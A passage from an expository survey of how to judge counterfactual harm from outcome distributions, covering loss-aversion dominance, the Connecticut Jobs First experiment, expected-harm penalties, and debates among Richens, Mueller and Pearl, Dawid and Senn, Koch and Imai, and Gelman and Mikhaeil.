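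Policy A has *loss aversion-sensitive dominance* over policy B if every such evaluator weakly prefers it. To state the condition in terms of distributions, let GA(x) be the share of people whose change under A is x or lower, and define GB(x) in the same way for B. Policy A dominates if, for every x > 0,

GA(−x) ≤ GB(−x), and

[1 − GA(x)] − GA(−x) ≥ [1 − GB(x)] − GB(−x).

The first line requires losses of x or more to be no more common under A than under B. The second requires the share of people who gain more than x, minus the share who lose x or more, to be at least as high under A as under B. Sufficiently fewer losses can therefore make up for fewer gains, but extra gains never make up for extra losses.

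Both lines appear when we write out the difference between the average values of A and B:

∫ [v′(−x) − v′(x)] [GB(−x) − GA(−x)] dx + ∫ v′(x) [GB(x) + GB(−x) − GA(x) − GA(−x)] dx,

with both integrals running over positive x. Loss aversion makes the first factor in the first integral non-negative, and v′(x) is non-negative because larger gains are never worse. The two conditions do the same for the remaining factors, so the difference cannot be negative.

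Suppose that the two policies affect 100 people as follows:

| | Lose 10 | No change | Gain 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 65 | 25 |
| Policy B | 30 | 30 | 40 |

Neither distribution of changes first-order dominates the other, because A has fewer losers and B has more winners. But every loss-averse evaluator weakly prefers A, because it has 20 fewer losers and its winners outnumber its losers by 15, compared with 10 in B.

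The criterion becomes much stricter when the alternative is the default itself, which changes nobody's outcome. Firpo and colleagues show that a policy then dominates only if it causes no losses, because an evaluator who gives weight only to losses counts as loss-averse and will reject any policy that leaves anyone worse off. In their example, equal numbers of people start with 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a policy moves them to 3, 2, 0 and 1 respectively. The policy passes the first-order test because the outcome distribution does not change, but half of the people lose 2. Some loss-averse evaluators favour the policy because of the large gain to those who started at 0, and others reject it.

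So a policy passes this version of the test against the default exactly when nobody suffers counterfactual harm. The criterion is more useful for choosing between policies that each harm some people.

Dominance with loss aversion can also reverse the ranking given by second-order dominance. When the chosen action replaces an even chance of 0 or 10 with a certain 5, half of the people gain 5 and half lose 5. A loss-averse evaluator gives the losses at least as much weight as the gains, so she weakly prefers the default. But every risk-averse evaluator who looks only at the outcomes weakly prefers the chosen action.

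### When only the outcome distributions are known

GA and GB describe changes in individual outcomes, so they depend on the coupling. *Welfare at Risk* (Fan et al., 2025) proves that the distribution of average changes within groups always second-order dominates the distribution of individual changes, so using the averages instead makes a policy look at least as safe as it is. In the blood-marker example, if survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the average change is −0.1 for patients with the marker and +0.5 for the others, but a patient whom the drug kills loses 1.

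If an analyst knows only the outcome distributions, Firpo and colleagues use the Makarov bounds, which also gave the limits on the fraction harmed. Let LA(x) and UA(x) be the lowest and highest possible values of GA(x), with LB and UB defined in the same way for B. Policy A certainly dominates if, for every x > 0,

LB(−x) − UA(−x) ≥ max{0, UA(x) − LB(x)}.

It certainly does not if, for some x > 0,

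UB(−x) − LA(−x) < LA(x) − UB(x).

Often neither holds, and the answer depends on the unknown coupling. Firpo and colleagues propose a statistical test that checks for violations of the second kind. This keeps it from rejecting true dominance too often, but it can fail to detect that a policy does not dominate.

### Jobs First in Connecticut

Firpo and colleagues applied their criterion to an American welfare reform. In the 1990s Connecticut replaced Aid to Families with Dependent Children, a long-running income support programme, with Jobs First, which was more generous but had a strict time limit. During the transition, an experiment randomly assigned 2,396 households to Jobs First and 2,407 to the old programme. Marianne Bitler, Jonah Gelbach and Hilary Hoynes had earlier found that Jobs First raised average income but left a significant number of households worse off, especially after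 the time limit.

Because the data recorded each household's income in several periods, Firpo and colleagues could measure changes directly and did not need the bounds. They compared the logarithm of average quarterly income before and after the time limit, so equal proportional changes count equally. They also tested the incomes after the limit for first-order dominance. A low p-value is evidence against the hypothesis:

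| Hypothesis | p-value, loss aversion (changes in income) | p-value, first-order dominance (income after the limit) |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs First dominates the old programme | less than 0.001 | 0.14 |
| The old programme dominates Jobs First | 0.92 | 0.34 |

The incomes alone gave no clear reason to reject either programme, but the changes counted strongly against Jobs First.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to Jobs First because its households received more generous support before the time limit and so had more to lose when that support ended. The later version of the paper avoids this by measuring changes from households' income before they entered either programme, and Jobs First still fails after the time limit. But a fall in income over time is not counterfactual harm, because a household on Jobs First could have become poorer than it was before the experiment and still be better off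 than it would have been under the old programme.

A policymaker may care about how much income people have as well as whether it has gone up or down, so the main criterion of Kobus and colleagues covers both. It requires loss aversion-sensitive dominance for changes in income, second-order dominance for incomes, and a condition on how the two are related. An evaluator who accepts this last condition would rather see losses fall on people with high incomes than on people with low ones.

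They tested this criterion and five variants on the Connecticut data, again measuring changes from income before the experiment. All six tests rejected the hypothesis that Jobs First dominates the old programme, with p-values of 0.02 or less. None rejected the hypothesis that the old programme dominates Jobs First, with p-values from 0.42 to 0.81. Jobs First did better mainly among higher-income households with large gains, while the old programme carried less risk of small losses.

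## Whether harm can be judged from outcome distributions alone

Loss-averse criteria depend on the coupling because they count individual losses. Some critics go further and hold that nothing can be a test for harm unless it does the same. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An action harms a person if and only if she is worse off than she would have been under the default.
2. Two populations can have the same outcome distributions under every action, even though the chosen action leaves more people worse off in one than in the other.
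3. A test that uses only outcome distributions gives the same result for both populations.
4. Such a test therefore cannot always be right about whether an action harms anyone.

The second premise is a mathematical fact, as groups A and B in the first section illustrate, and the third is true by definition. An action that fails the dominance test must harm someone, so the conclusion matters to the test only when an action passes.

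A defender of the test can deny the first premise and define harm differently. She can also accept the argument but reply that outcome distributions still contain everything we can learn about harm from a trial, or everything that should affect a choice. What harm is, what we can know about it and what should guide a decision are separate questions.

### Expected harm

Richens and colleagues turn the first premise into a quantity. For a patient who has had some treatment and some outcome, a causal model gives the probability of each outcome she would have had under the default. Her harm is the average amount by which the default would have given her more utility, counting zero wherever it would have done no better. Averaging this over the outcomes that the treatment might produce gives its *expected harm*, which a doctor can use before deciding. If utility is simply equal to the outcome,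 then

expected harm = E[max(0, Y0 − Y1)] and expected benefit = E[max(0, Y1 − Y0)].

When patients can only live or die, expected harm is the fraction harmed.

Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the average effect, E[Y1] − E[Y0]. A trial therefore determines this difference, but usually not benefit or harm separately. In the drug example, group A has a benefit of 20 and a harm of 0 per 100 patients, while group B has a benefit of 50 and a harm of 30. The average effect is 20 per 100 in both groups, so someone who cares only about average outcomes treats them alike. A *harm-averse* decision-maker weighs each unit of harm as much as 1 + λ units of benefit. With λ = 1, the drug scores 20 in group A and 50 − 60 = −10 in group B, so she would use it only in group A.

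Richens and colleagues derive their figures for the two treatments in the first section from a model in which half of the patients would recover untreated and, independently, 20 per cent have a fatal allergy to treatment 2. Treatment 2 therefore harms the 10 per cent of patients (0.5 × 0.2) who are allergic to it and would have recovered untreated, while treatment 1 harms nobody. The two treatments have identical outcome distributions, and both pass the dominance test.

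The 10 per cent figure depends on the assumption of independence. If all the allergic patients would have died anyway, treatment 2 harms nobody, and if all of them would have recovered, it harms 20 per cent of all patients. Causes of death recorded in a trial could distinguish the two treatments, because only treatment 2 causes fatal allergic reactions, but they could not show how many of those patients would otherwise have lived.

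People who agree about every potential outcome can still disagree about harm. Beckers and colleagues count 16 per cent of patients as harmed by treatment 1, because four fifths of those who die after it would have survived on treatment 2. They object that Richens and colleagues use too simple a notion of causation. So the first premise is disputed even among those who think that harm requires counterfactuals.

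### Models with the same distributions

Richens and colleagues prove a general version of the second premise. They start with a model in which each action leads to either its best or its worst outcome, and a person's outcomes under different actions are independent. They then add the same amount of probability to each of the two cases where the outcomes under the chosen action and the default match, and subtract that amount from each of the two cases where they differ. This leaves both outcome distributions unchanged.

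Applied to the drug example, this method produces groups A and B:

| Patients, per 100 | Independent outcomes | 16 more in each matching row (group A) | 14 fewer in each matching row (group B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive either way (match) | 24 | 40 | 10 |
| Die either way (match) | 24 | 40 | 10 |
| Survive only with the drug | 36 | 20 | 50 |
| Survive only without it | 16 | 0 | 30 |

The method works only if the result of each action is uncertain and the best outcome under each is better than the worst under the other. If every patient survived on the drug, for example, only one coupling would be possible.

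### The theorem on harmful objectives

Richens and colleagues use this construction to argue that AI systems need counterfactual reasoning to avoid causing harm. They call an objective *factual* if it is the expected value of a score that depends only on the action, the context and the outcome that actually occurs. Expected utility is one example. An action is *strictly harmful* if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. An objective is strictly harmful if maximising it can lead to a strictly harmful action.

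Their theorem requires a default action and two others. In at least one context, for any two of the three, the best outcome under each must be better for the person affected than the worst outcome under the other. Under these conditions, every factual objective becomes strictly harmful after some change in how outcomes come about, even if the agent retrains after the change. With only one action besides the default, they prove this for the person's own expected utility. The two results assume that nothing unobserved influences both the action and the outcome.

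The proof of the theorem uses outcome probabilities that give all three actions, a default and two alternatives, the same expected utility. It compares two models with the same outcome distributions. The first alternative is more harmful than the second in one model and less harmful in the other. A factual objective gives each action the same score in both models, so it cannot favour the less harmful alternative in both.

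This step compares the two alternatives with each other, so the default must not be available. If it were, an objective that always favoured the default would be a counterexample, because the default's expected harm is zero by definition.

The dominance test compares whole distributions rather than maximising an average, so it is not a factual objective in this sense. But the proof relies only on the two models having the same outcome distributions, so the argument extends to any rule based only on those distributions. If two treatments have the same distribution and both pass the test, no such rule can tell which one harms fewer people.

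This limit also affects agents that try to minimise counterfactual harm. The two models in the proof would produce the same trial data, so an agent could not tell from a trial which model was correct. For cases where the causal model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest assuming the greatest harm consistent with the data. When the data come only from a trial, this rule also depends only on outcome distributions. It gives treatments 1 and 2 the same score, since either could harm up to 20 per cent of patients. An agent following the rule would also assume that the drug in the running example harms 40 of every 100 patients, and so would reject it if λ is greater than 0.5.

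The paper's applied example, on doses of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, avoids this problem by assuming a coupling. The model gives each patient the same random terms at every dose, which can't be tested with data from the trials behind it. Under this assumption, a dose slightly below the one with the best average effect reduces the benefit by 2 per cent and the expected harm by 90 per cent.

In the example of Alice's investment, the dominance test does better than the factual objective that the paper criticises. An AI assistant that maximises average return minus a penalty for variance never makes the trade that adds a guaranteed $10, whatever the size of the penalty. If the penalty is large enough, the assistant cancels the investment for a guaranteed $80, which fails the dominance test. The test passes the trade, and this is correct because the true coupling between the trade and the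 default is the harmless one.

### Men and women with the same average effect

Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, argue that data on people's own choices can reveal harm that a trial leaves hidden. They imagine a drug for a deadly disease, a trial of the drug, and a later survey of patients who were free to take it or not:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Survived in the trial with the drug | 489 of 1,000 | 490 of 1,000 |
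| Survived in the trial without it | 210 of 1,000 | 210 of 1,000 |
| Chose the drug in the survey and survived | 378 of 1,400 | 980 of 1,400 |
| Avoided the drug in the survey and survived | 420 of 600 | 420 of 600 |

In the trial, the drug raises survival by 28 percentage points among men and 27.9 among women (which Mueller and Pearl round to 28), so it passes the dominance test for both sexes. The trial data alone are consistent with the drug harming anywhere from zero to 21 per cent of either sex.

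In the survey, where men chose for themselves whether to take the drug, 70 per cent survived, but only 49 per cent would survive if all of them took it. So at least 21 per cent of men avoid the drug and live, but would die if they took it. No more than 21 per cent can be harmed, because only 21 per cent would survive if none took the drug. The drug therefore harms exactly 21 per cent of men and saves 49 per cent.

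Any woman whom the drug would save either chose it and survived, as 18.9 per cent of women in the survey did, or avoided it and died, as 9 per cent did. The drug therefore saves at most 27.9 per cent of women. The average effect, which is the share saved minus the share harmed, is also 27.9 points, so the drug harms no women.

Both arguments assume that the trial and the survey drew on the same population, and that a person who takes the drug has the same outcome whether she chose it or a researcher assigned it.

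Mueller and Pearl adjusted the figures to get exact answers. If 490 women had survived on the drug instead of 489, the data would be inconsistent. Women who avoid the drug but would survive if they took it would have to make up 30.1 per cent of all women, when only 30 per cent avoid it. In a real trial with 1,000 women in each arm, chance alone could easily move the survival rate by a percentage point or two. Real data would usually give a range for the fraction harmed.

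### What the survey reveals

The survey helps because it reveals a covariate, namely which treatment each person would choose. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, show how to combine it with the trial. Men who would choose the drug and survive on it make up 49 per cent of all men. In the trial, 49 per cent of all men survive on the drug, which leaves no survivors among the men who would avoid it. The same subtraction fills in the other gaps:

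| Patients | Survive with the drug | Survive without it | Dominance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who would choose the drug | 27% | 0% | Passes |
| Women who would avoid it | 100% | 70% | Passes |
| Men who would choose the drug | 70% | 0% | Passes |
| Men who would avoid it | 0% | 70% | Fails |

Dawid and Senn point out that the data determine the fraction harmed exactly because every row contains a 0 or a 100. Every man who avoids the drug would die if he took it, and every man who chooses it would die without it. Real patients are unlikely to judge so reliably which option is better for them.

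Mueller and Pearl used the same example in 2023 to criticise Sarvet and Stensrud's definition of interventionist harm. They argued that an analyst who looks only at average effects would miss the danger to men, and that good decisions therefore require counterfactuals. They compared counterfactuals to imaginary numbers, which help solve problems about real quantities.

In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) reply that this comparison is unfair because Mueller and Pearl use the survey only in the counterfactual analysis. If the interventionist analysis also uses the survey, it shows that the drug lowers survival by 70 percentage points among men who would avoid it, a group doctors can recognise by asking patients what they want.

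Sarvet and Stensrud prove that this agreement is general when patients can only live or die and the trial and survey describe the same population. Harm to some patients can then be proved from the data exactly when the average effect is negative in at least one of the two groups divided by intended treatment. With two outcomes, a negative average effect is the same as failing the dominance test. Running the test separately by intended treatment therefore detects harm whenever a counterfactual analysis of the same data can.

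This is a strong answer about what we can know, but it covers only whether the data prove that some harm occurs. In the running example, neither analysis detects harm, although the drug may harm up to 40 per cent of patients. A regulator who compares average outcomes would approve the drug, but a harm-averse one might still refuse.

Both analyses also assume that the two sets of data are comparable, which Dawid and Senn think is rarely true. They cite the TARGET study of patients with osteoarthritis, in which some centres randomly assigned patients to the painkillers lumiracoxib or naproxen, and others to lumiracoxib or ibuprofen, under nearly identical protocols. Patients in the two groups of centres differed in important ways from the start, and outcomes differed even among those who took lumiracoxib. Patients in a trial and a market survey would probably differ more.

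### Whether harm should guide the choice

Dawid and Senn would give each patient the treatment with the higher chance of recovery, given everything known about that patient. No other rule that uses the same information leads to more recoveries. They consider a doctor who knows that the drug saves 49 per cent of men and harms 21 per cent, but doesn't know which treatment a particular man would choose. If she counts each harm three times as much as each benefit, she will withhold the drug, because 49 is less than 3 × 21. If she does this for all men, 21 per cent survive instead of 49. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how this could be ethical.

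The example shows how many lives can be lost through harm-aversion, but a harm-averse doctor already accepts that she will save fewer people, because she thinks killing a patient is worse than failing to save one. Sarvet and Stensrud question this asymmetry: withholding a drug from someone it would kill saves one life, and so does giving it to someone it would save. People who distinguish harmful acts from harmful omissions will not find this decisive, since they deny that counting lives settles which choice is right.

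In this example, the doctor can do better than either rule by letting each man choose whether to take the drug, since 70 per cent of men then survive. For women, the same policy would be worse than giving them all the drug, because about 40 per cent would survive instead of 49 per cent.

### Which counterfactual judgements a trial can support

Some judgements about what would have happened can be made from the outcome distributions alone. Koch and Imai (2026), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, study losses that can depend on a person's outcomes under every available option. They assume *strong ignorability*, meaning that among people with the same recorded features, treatment is as good as random and every option has some chance of being chosen. Under this assumption, the data determine the expected loss if and only if the loss is *additive*, meaning a sum of terms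 that each involve only one potential outcome.

The reason is easiest to see with two outcomes, 1 for survival and 0 for death. Suppose an evaluator gives a weight of w to each patient the drug kills and a weight of 1 to each patient it saves. Compared with withholding the drug, the loss from giving it to a patient is

wY0(1 − Y1) − Y1(1 − Y0) = wY0 − Y1 + (1 − w)Y0Y1.

Let Y1 and Y0 be 1 if a patient would survive with and without the drug, respectively, and 0 otherwise. Let w be how bad the evaluator considers killing a patient relative to failing to save one. A trial gives the averages of Y0 and Y1, but not the average of their product, which is 1 for patients who would survive either way. If w = 1, the product cancels out of the evaluator's calculation, and the evaluator approves of the drug exactly when it passes the dominance test. If killing is worse than failing to save, w is greater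 than 1, and the verdict also depends on the average of the product.

With only two options, every additive loss ranks policies the same way as some *standard loss*, which depends only on the decision and the outcome that follows it. With three or more options, an additive loss can lead to different choices. In Koch and Imai's example, a judge can release a defendant before trial, release him under supervision or detain him. The judge may regret detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released. This regret involves only one potential outcome besides the actual one, and it enters the loss as a separate term, so the loss is additive. An extra penalty for a crime that supervision would have prevented would make the loss non-additive, because the penalty depends on what the defendant would do both when released and when supervised.

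Suppose that 90 per cent of defendants in each of two groups would commit no crime under supervision. If released without it, 90 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second would commit no crime. A standard loss must rank supervision and detention the same way for both groups, because supervision gives both the same crime rate and detention prevents crime in both. A judge who also regrets needless detention may choose supervision for the first group and detention for the second. The dominance test also leaves out the third option, release without supervision, because it compares one action with one default.

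### When outcomes depend on chance

So far we have assumed that every patient has a definite outcome under each action, even though nobody can observe both. Dawid and Senn doubt that such outcomes exist. They think the idea makes sense only if the present state of the world and the laws of physics determine everything that happens. Even then, they say, it is hard to allow for events that affect the patient after treatment.

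In *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Watson and Beckers (2026) analyze harm in models where chance remains after all the causes are fixed. The causes give a patient a chance r1 of recovering with treatment and r0 without it. Watson and Beckers treat the two outcomes as independent given those causes, so the probability that she would recover without treatment but not with it is r0(1 − r1).

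If a patient dies after treatment in such a model, no fact about her or her situation settles whether she would have lived without treatment. She would only have had a chance r0 of living. The probability of harm is then the probability of an event rather than the share of people who belong to a harmed type.

On this account, even a treatment that changes no one's chances can have a probability of harm. If every patient has a 50 per cent chance of recovery with or without a sugar pill, the pill's probability of harm is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent. Watson and Beckers accept that almost every treatment has some probability of harm in this sense. They suggest that a decision-maker could use the figure for an ineffective treatment as a guide to how much weight to give harm.

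Watson and Beckers prove that their models, which allow for chance, permit exactly the same couplings as deterministic ones, so the data alone give the same bounds on the fraction harmed. But allowing for chance lets the analyst replace the assumption that the treatment leaves nobody worse off with a weaker one, that it never lowers anyone's chance of recovery. This means that the treatment passes the dominance test for every individual's prospects. For the drug in the running example, the weaker assumption reduces the greatest possible fraction harmed from 40 to 20 per cent.

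Watson and Beckers illustrate this with the men's trial results and a different survey. Of every 100 people in the survey, 28 choose treatment and recover, 42 choose it and don't, 14 avoid it and recover, and 16 avoid it and don't. A doctor who counts harm three times as much as benefit should treat if the probability of harm is below 14 per cent:

| Data and assumptions | Greatest possible probability of harm | Decision |
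|---|---|---|
| Trial only | 21% | Undecided |
| Trial and survey | 16% | Undecided |
| Trial and survey, if treatment never lowers anyone's chance | 11.5% | Treat |
| Trial and survey, if treatment never leaves anyone worse off | 0% | Treat |

The doctor can therefore decide without knowing the exact probability of harm. This partly answers Dawid and Senn's complaint that ranges for that probability do little to guide treatment. In one of their examples, the range is 0 to 12 per cent, so a doctor with the same weights should treat the patient whatever the true probability is.

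In the model that reaches 11.5 per cent, however, harm occurs only among people whose chance of recovery is the same with and without treatment. These people seem to have no complaint against the doctor. If harming someone instead means worsening her prospects, neither they nor those who take the sugar pill are harmed. The dominance test is then the right test for harm, provided it compares each person's own chances. But a trial can estimate only average chances within groups. In Mueller and Pearl's example, the drug passes the test for men as a whole but cuts the chance of survival from 70 per cent to zero for men who would choose not to take it.

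## How avoiding counterfactual harm can favour a dominated option

A test that uses only outcome distributions can miss harm to individuals. A rule that penalises counterfactual harm has the converse problem: it can reject an action that improves a person's prospects. Suppose a fair coin determines how a patient fares:

| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chosen action | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
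| Change | +1.1 | −0.9 | +0.1 |

The chosen action passes the dominance test, because it gives 0.1 or 1.1 with equal probability while the default gives 0 or 1. But if the coin lands tails, the patient ends up 0.9 worse off than she would have been. The expected harm is therefore 0.45, and the expected benefit is 0.55. If each unit of harm counts as much as 1 + λ units of benefit, as in the penalty that Richens and colleagues propose, the action scores

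0.55 − 0.45(1 + λ) = 0.1 − 0.45λ.

With λ = 1 the score is −0.35, so a harm-averse decision-maker keeps the default. She does so whenever λ is greater than 2/9.

With a smaller penalty, the same problem still arises in other cases. If the action gives 1 + e on heads and e on tails, where e is a small positive number, it raises the average by e and its expected harm is (1 − e)/2. For any λ above zero, the penalty outweighs the gain once e is small enough.

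The decision also depends on which outcome goes with which side of the coin. If the action gave 0.1 on heads and 1.1 on tails, its distribution would be the same, but it would harm nobody and the decision-maker would accept it.

### Aversion to risk in the difference one makes

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, find the same conflict in a common way of thinking about charity. Some donors are risk-averse about the difference they make compared with doing nothing, so they prefer a certain difference to an uncertain one with the same average. The harm penalty is a limited form of this attitude because it applies only to gambles that might leave things worse than the default.

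For example, a donor with $1,000 might think each of two charities has a 50 per cent chance of doing no good. Splitting the money could cut the chance of achieving nothing to 25 per cent, so she splits it, even though she thinks one charity is slightly better on average. Greaves and colleagues say many people reason like this. They point out that being risk-averse about the total amount of good in the world would not support the same argument.

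In their main example, a coin toss determines how good the world will be:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 20 + x |

For any positive x, option B dominates option A, because it offers an even chance of 10 or 20 + x instead of 10 or 20. But A is certain to make a difference of 10, while B makes a difference of either 0 or 20 + x. If x is small enough, anyone averse to risk in the difference she makes will choose A. An agent who values each difference at its square root does so until x reaches 20, when ½√(20 + x) equals √10. (The paper gives the limit as 2.5, which appears to be a slip.)

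Neither option can leave the world worse than doing nothing would, so someone who only penalised harm would choose B. Aversion to harm is therefore not the only attitude to differences that can conflict with dominance. An agent who maximises the expected difference avoids the conflict, because measuring from the default lowers every option's average by the same amount.

Greaves and colleagues argue that a benevolent person wants the world to be better, and so should care about how likely each outcome is but not about which side of the coin produces it. She should therefore choose B. They acknowledge that the cautious donor respects dominance in another sense, since she never prefers a dominated distribution of *differences*. But an option can have a better distribution of differences and a worse distribution of outcomes, and they think benevolence is about outcomes.

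They also argue that people with this attitude can jointly make things worse. Rio and Renzo each choose between two projects. The safe one saves two lives but does a small amount of harm, x. The risky one is equally likely to save nobody or four people. If both men choose it, exactly one of them will succeed. If x is small enough, each prefers the safe project. Together they save four lives and do 2x of harm. If both had chosen the risky project, they would certainly have saved four lives and done no harm.

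Benevolent people can also fail to coordinate because one of them is mistaken about what the other will do. But Rio and Renzo can know all the relevant facts, so Greaves and colleagues attribute the failure to their preferences. They don't consider the argument conclusive. People who care only about the total good can end up in a similar position if some are more risk-averse than others. Rio and Renzo could also avoid the bad result by caring about risk in the difference they make together, although it would then be hard to explain why the group should include only the two of them.

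The harm penalty can lead to the same kind of failure. Suppose one official can take the action from the coin example, which changes the total by +1.1 on heads and −0.9 on tails, and a second official can take an action that changes it by −0.9 on heads and +1.1 on tails. With λ = 1, both refuse to act. If both had acted, the total would have risen by 0.2 whichever way the coin landed. If both actions affect the same patient, she misses a certain gain and nobody is protected from harm. If they affect different patients, one of the two would certainly have lost 0.9 had both officials acted.

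### Two games of Russian roulette

In *Russian roulette*, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025) apply the asymmetry to a choice between two guns. The default gun has six chambers and the alternative has seven, with one chamber loaded in each. Switching lowers the chance of death from 1/6 to 1/7, so it passes the dominance test.

Gelman and Mikhaeil use a utility function that other researchers have proposed as a version of "first, do no harm". It assigns +0.5 to a switch that saves the player and −1 to one that kills her. This is the same as λ = 1. If the results of the two guns are independent, there are 42 equally likely cases:

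| Result for the player | Cases out of 42 | Value of switching in each |
|---|---|---|
| Survives with either gun | 30 | 0 |
| Dies with either gun | 1 | 0 |
| Survives only with the seven-chamber gun | 6 | +0.5 |
| Survives only with the six-chamber gun | 5 | −1 |

The expected value of switching is (6 × 0.5 − 5)/42 = −1/21, so the rule favours the gun that is more likely to kill. It does so whenever a death caused by switching counts more than 1.2 times as much as a life saved. Gelman and Mikhaeil say this makes no sense.

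The result depends on the guns being independent. Suppose instead that one random number between 0 and 1 controls both, so that the six-chamber gun fires if the number is below 1/6 and the seven-chamber gun fires if it is below 1/7. Switching to the seven-chamber gun then never kills anyone who would have lived, so the rule favours switching. A player following the rule would need to know how the two mechanisms are connected, even though she will use only one.

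One solution is to return to a utility function that depends only on whether the player survives. Gelman and Mikhaeil reject this as too easy, because it abandons the principle that motivated the asymmetry. They propose treating each potential outcome as random. The player then has a 5/6 chance of surviving with one gun and a 6/7 chance with the other, rather than a fixed but unknown result with each. We work out the value of each prospect before applying the asymmetry. Switching improves her chance by 1/42, and half of that is 1/84, which is positive.

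Gelman and Mikhaeil do not recommend this for every case with the same numbers. Suppose an antidote to a deadly snakebite works perfectly except in the 1/6 of people with a certain genetic condition. A new antidote works perfectly except in the 1/7 with an unrelated genetic condition. The doctor knows nothing about a patient's genes and can try only one antidote. The calculation again gives −1/21, but here they are willing to accept the result. The patients whom the switch would kill differ from the others before treatment, whereas in the roulette game switching harms no identifiable person.

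This distinction is hard to draw precisely. In another of Gelman and Mikhaeil's examples, a company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, and could instead lose those whose numbers are divisible by 7. The result for each customer is already fixed, but they think it could make sense to treat it as chance, because nothing relevant distinguishes the customers who would be lost. A gene that affects only a person's response to one antidote seems much like such a number. Gelman and Mikhaeil accept that the right description depends on why someone wanted an asymmetric utility function.

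### A defence of asymmetric utilities

In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) reply that the same ranking can be reasonable elsewhere. They imagine a judge who can release defendants or impose cash bail, which may keep them in jail until trial. With the roulette figures, 5/6 of defendants avoid rearrest if released and 6/7 do so under bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest in about 14 per cent of cases and causes one in about 12 per cent. A judge who thinks the state should be especially reluctant to cause harm by coercion might prefer release. But bail also restricts people's freedom, which is a reason to avoid it even if the judge doesn't compare potential outcomes. The example would be more convincing if the two options differed only in their effects on rearrest.

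Koch and colleagues also respond to the charge that asymmetric utilities are incoherent. The usual standard of coherence is the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which include transitivity and characterise people who maximise expected utility. Preferences based on an asymmetric utility can violate these axioms if we describe outcomes only as life or death, but they satisfy the axioms if we also describe what would have happened otherwise. Surviving when the other gun would have killed you is then a different outcome from surviving when it would not have. Koch and colleagues give a similar answer to Sawant and Stensrud, who argue that rankings by counterfactual harm can be intransitive. The roulette player can therefore be consistent, but she still accepts a higher chance of death.

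Their objection to random potential outcomes is that the utility function may not determine how to apply it to probabilities. When Y1 and Y0 can only be 0 or 1, the value of switching is half of Y1 − Y0 for a gain and the whole of it for a loss. We can also write it as

0.5(1 − Y0)Y1 − Y0(1 − Y1).

The two versions agree for every combination of life and death. But if we replace Y0 and Y1 with the survival chances 5/6 and 6/7, the first gives 1/84 and the second gives −1/21. Gelman and Mikhaeil specify the version they want, but someone who started from a table of payoffs would have to choose between them.

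Koch and colleagues add that under mild conditions, when there are only two options, the proposal favours the same option as some utility function that ignores counterfactuals. In the roulette game, it favours the gun with the better chance of survival, and the extra weight on killing makes no difference.

The weight can still matter when a policy affects different types of people. Gelman and Mikhaeil discuss a headache treatment that does nothing for patients with migraines but gives other patients some chance of relief. A new treatment helps some migraine patients but works less well for patients without migraines. Suppose half the patients have migraines, and the new treatment raises their chance of relief from 0 to 30 per cent while lowering everyone else's from 80 to 60 per cent. Out of every 100 patients, those with migraines gain 15 expected recoveries and the rest lose 10. If losses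 count double, the old treatment ranks higher, even though the new one raises the overall rate of relief from 40 to 45 per cent.

Gelman and Mikhaeil's proposal therefore prevents harm-aversion from reducing an individual's chances of survival, but it can still favour a dominated distribution for a population. That seems defensible in this example, because the new treatment worsens the prospects of half the patients.

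### Whether "first, do no harm" supports the asymmetry

In the May 2026 blog post *The Application Matters*, Mikhaeil asks whether the medical maxim supports these utility functions. An earlier version of Koch and colleagues' reply cited the maxim to defend a doctor who prefers standard care to a treatment with better expected results. The maxim does not appear in the Hippocratic Oath, and Mikhaeil cites work by Cedric Smith that traces it to the seventeenth-century English physician Thomas Sydenham.

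Taken literally, the maxim to do no harm would rule out most of medicine. The American physician Louis Lasagna objected that only inert remedies are guaranteed to do no harm, and that doctors should balance possible gains against possible harm. Supporters of asymmetric utilities agree that benefits can outweigh harm, but once they give up the literal reading, they cannot use the maxim to decide how much extra weight harm should have.

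A related passage in the Hippocratic *Epidemics* tells physicians to make a habit of helping, or at least of doing no harm. Mikhaeil interprets this as a commitment to respect each patient and uphold the profession's standards, not as a formula for choosing treatments. On this view, statisticians should estimate benefits and risks, and patients should weigh them according to their own values.

Letting people decide for themselves would settle the roulette case, since almost anyone forced to play would choose the seven-chamber gun. Snakebite patients who knew nothing about their genes would likewise choose the new antidote. But those who knew they had the condition that makes it fail would object, so a regulator who had to choose one antidote for everybody could not satisfy both groups.

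A reader's comment on the post compares the asymmetry to *omission bias*, the tendency to give less weight to harm caused by inaction than to harm caused by action. The reader imagines people who do not know whether they will be among the few killed by a vaccine's side effects or the many more killed by the disease, and argues that they would reject a rule that withheld the vaccine. This is a stronger objection to the asymmetry than the maxim's history, because a doctor can believe that killing is worse than letting die without relying on Hippocrates or Sydenham.

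### Sorting states by value

St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, suggests a way to keep caring about differences without choosing dominated options. One motivation is that almost any action may change which chance events occur. Suppose that there is a 50 per cent chance of a tornado whatever we do, but that acting would bring one exactly when doing nothing would not:

| | State a | State b |
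|---|---|---|
| Default | 0 (tornado) | 1 (no tornado) |
| Chosen action | 1 (no tornado) | 0 (tornado) |

The action and the default have identical distributions of outcomes, but a person who is averse to risk in the difference she makes prefers the default. She still prefers it if the action also brings a small, certain benefit.

Rare disasters can have the same effect. Suppose a disaster costing 1,000 has a 10 per cent chance of occurring under either action, independently. The chance that it would occur only under the chosen action is then 9 per cent. With λ = 1, a harm-averse person would turn down the action even if it brought a guaranteed gain of 80. St Jules worries that such effects could lead people to do nothing in general.

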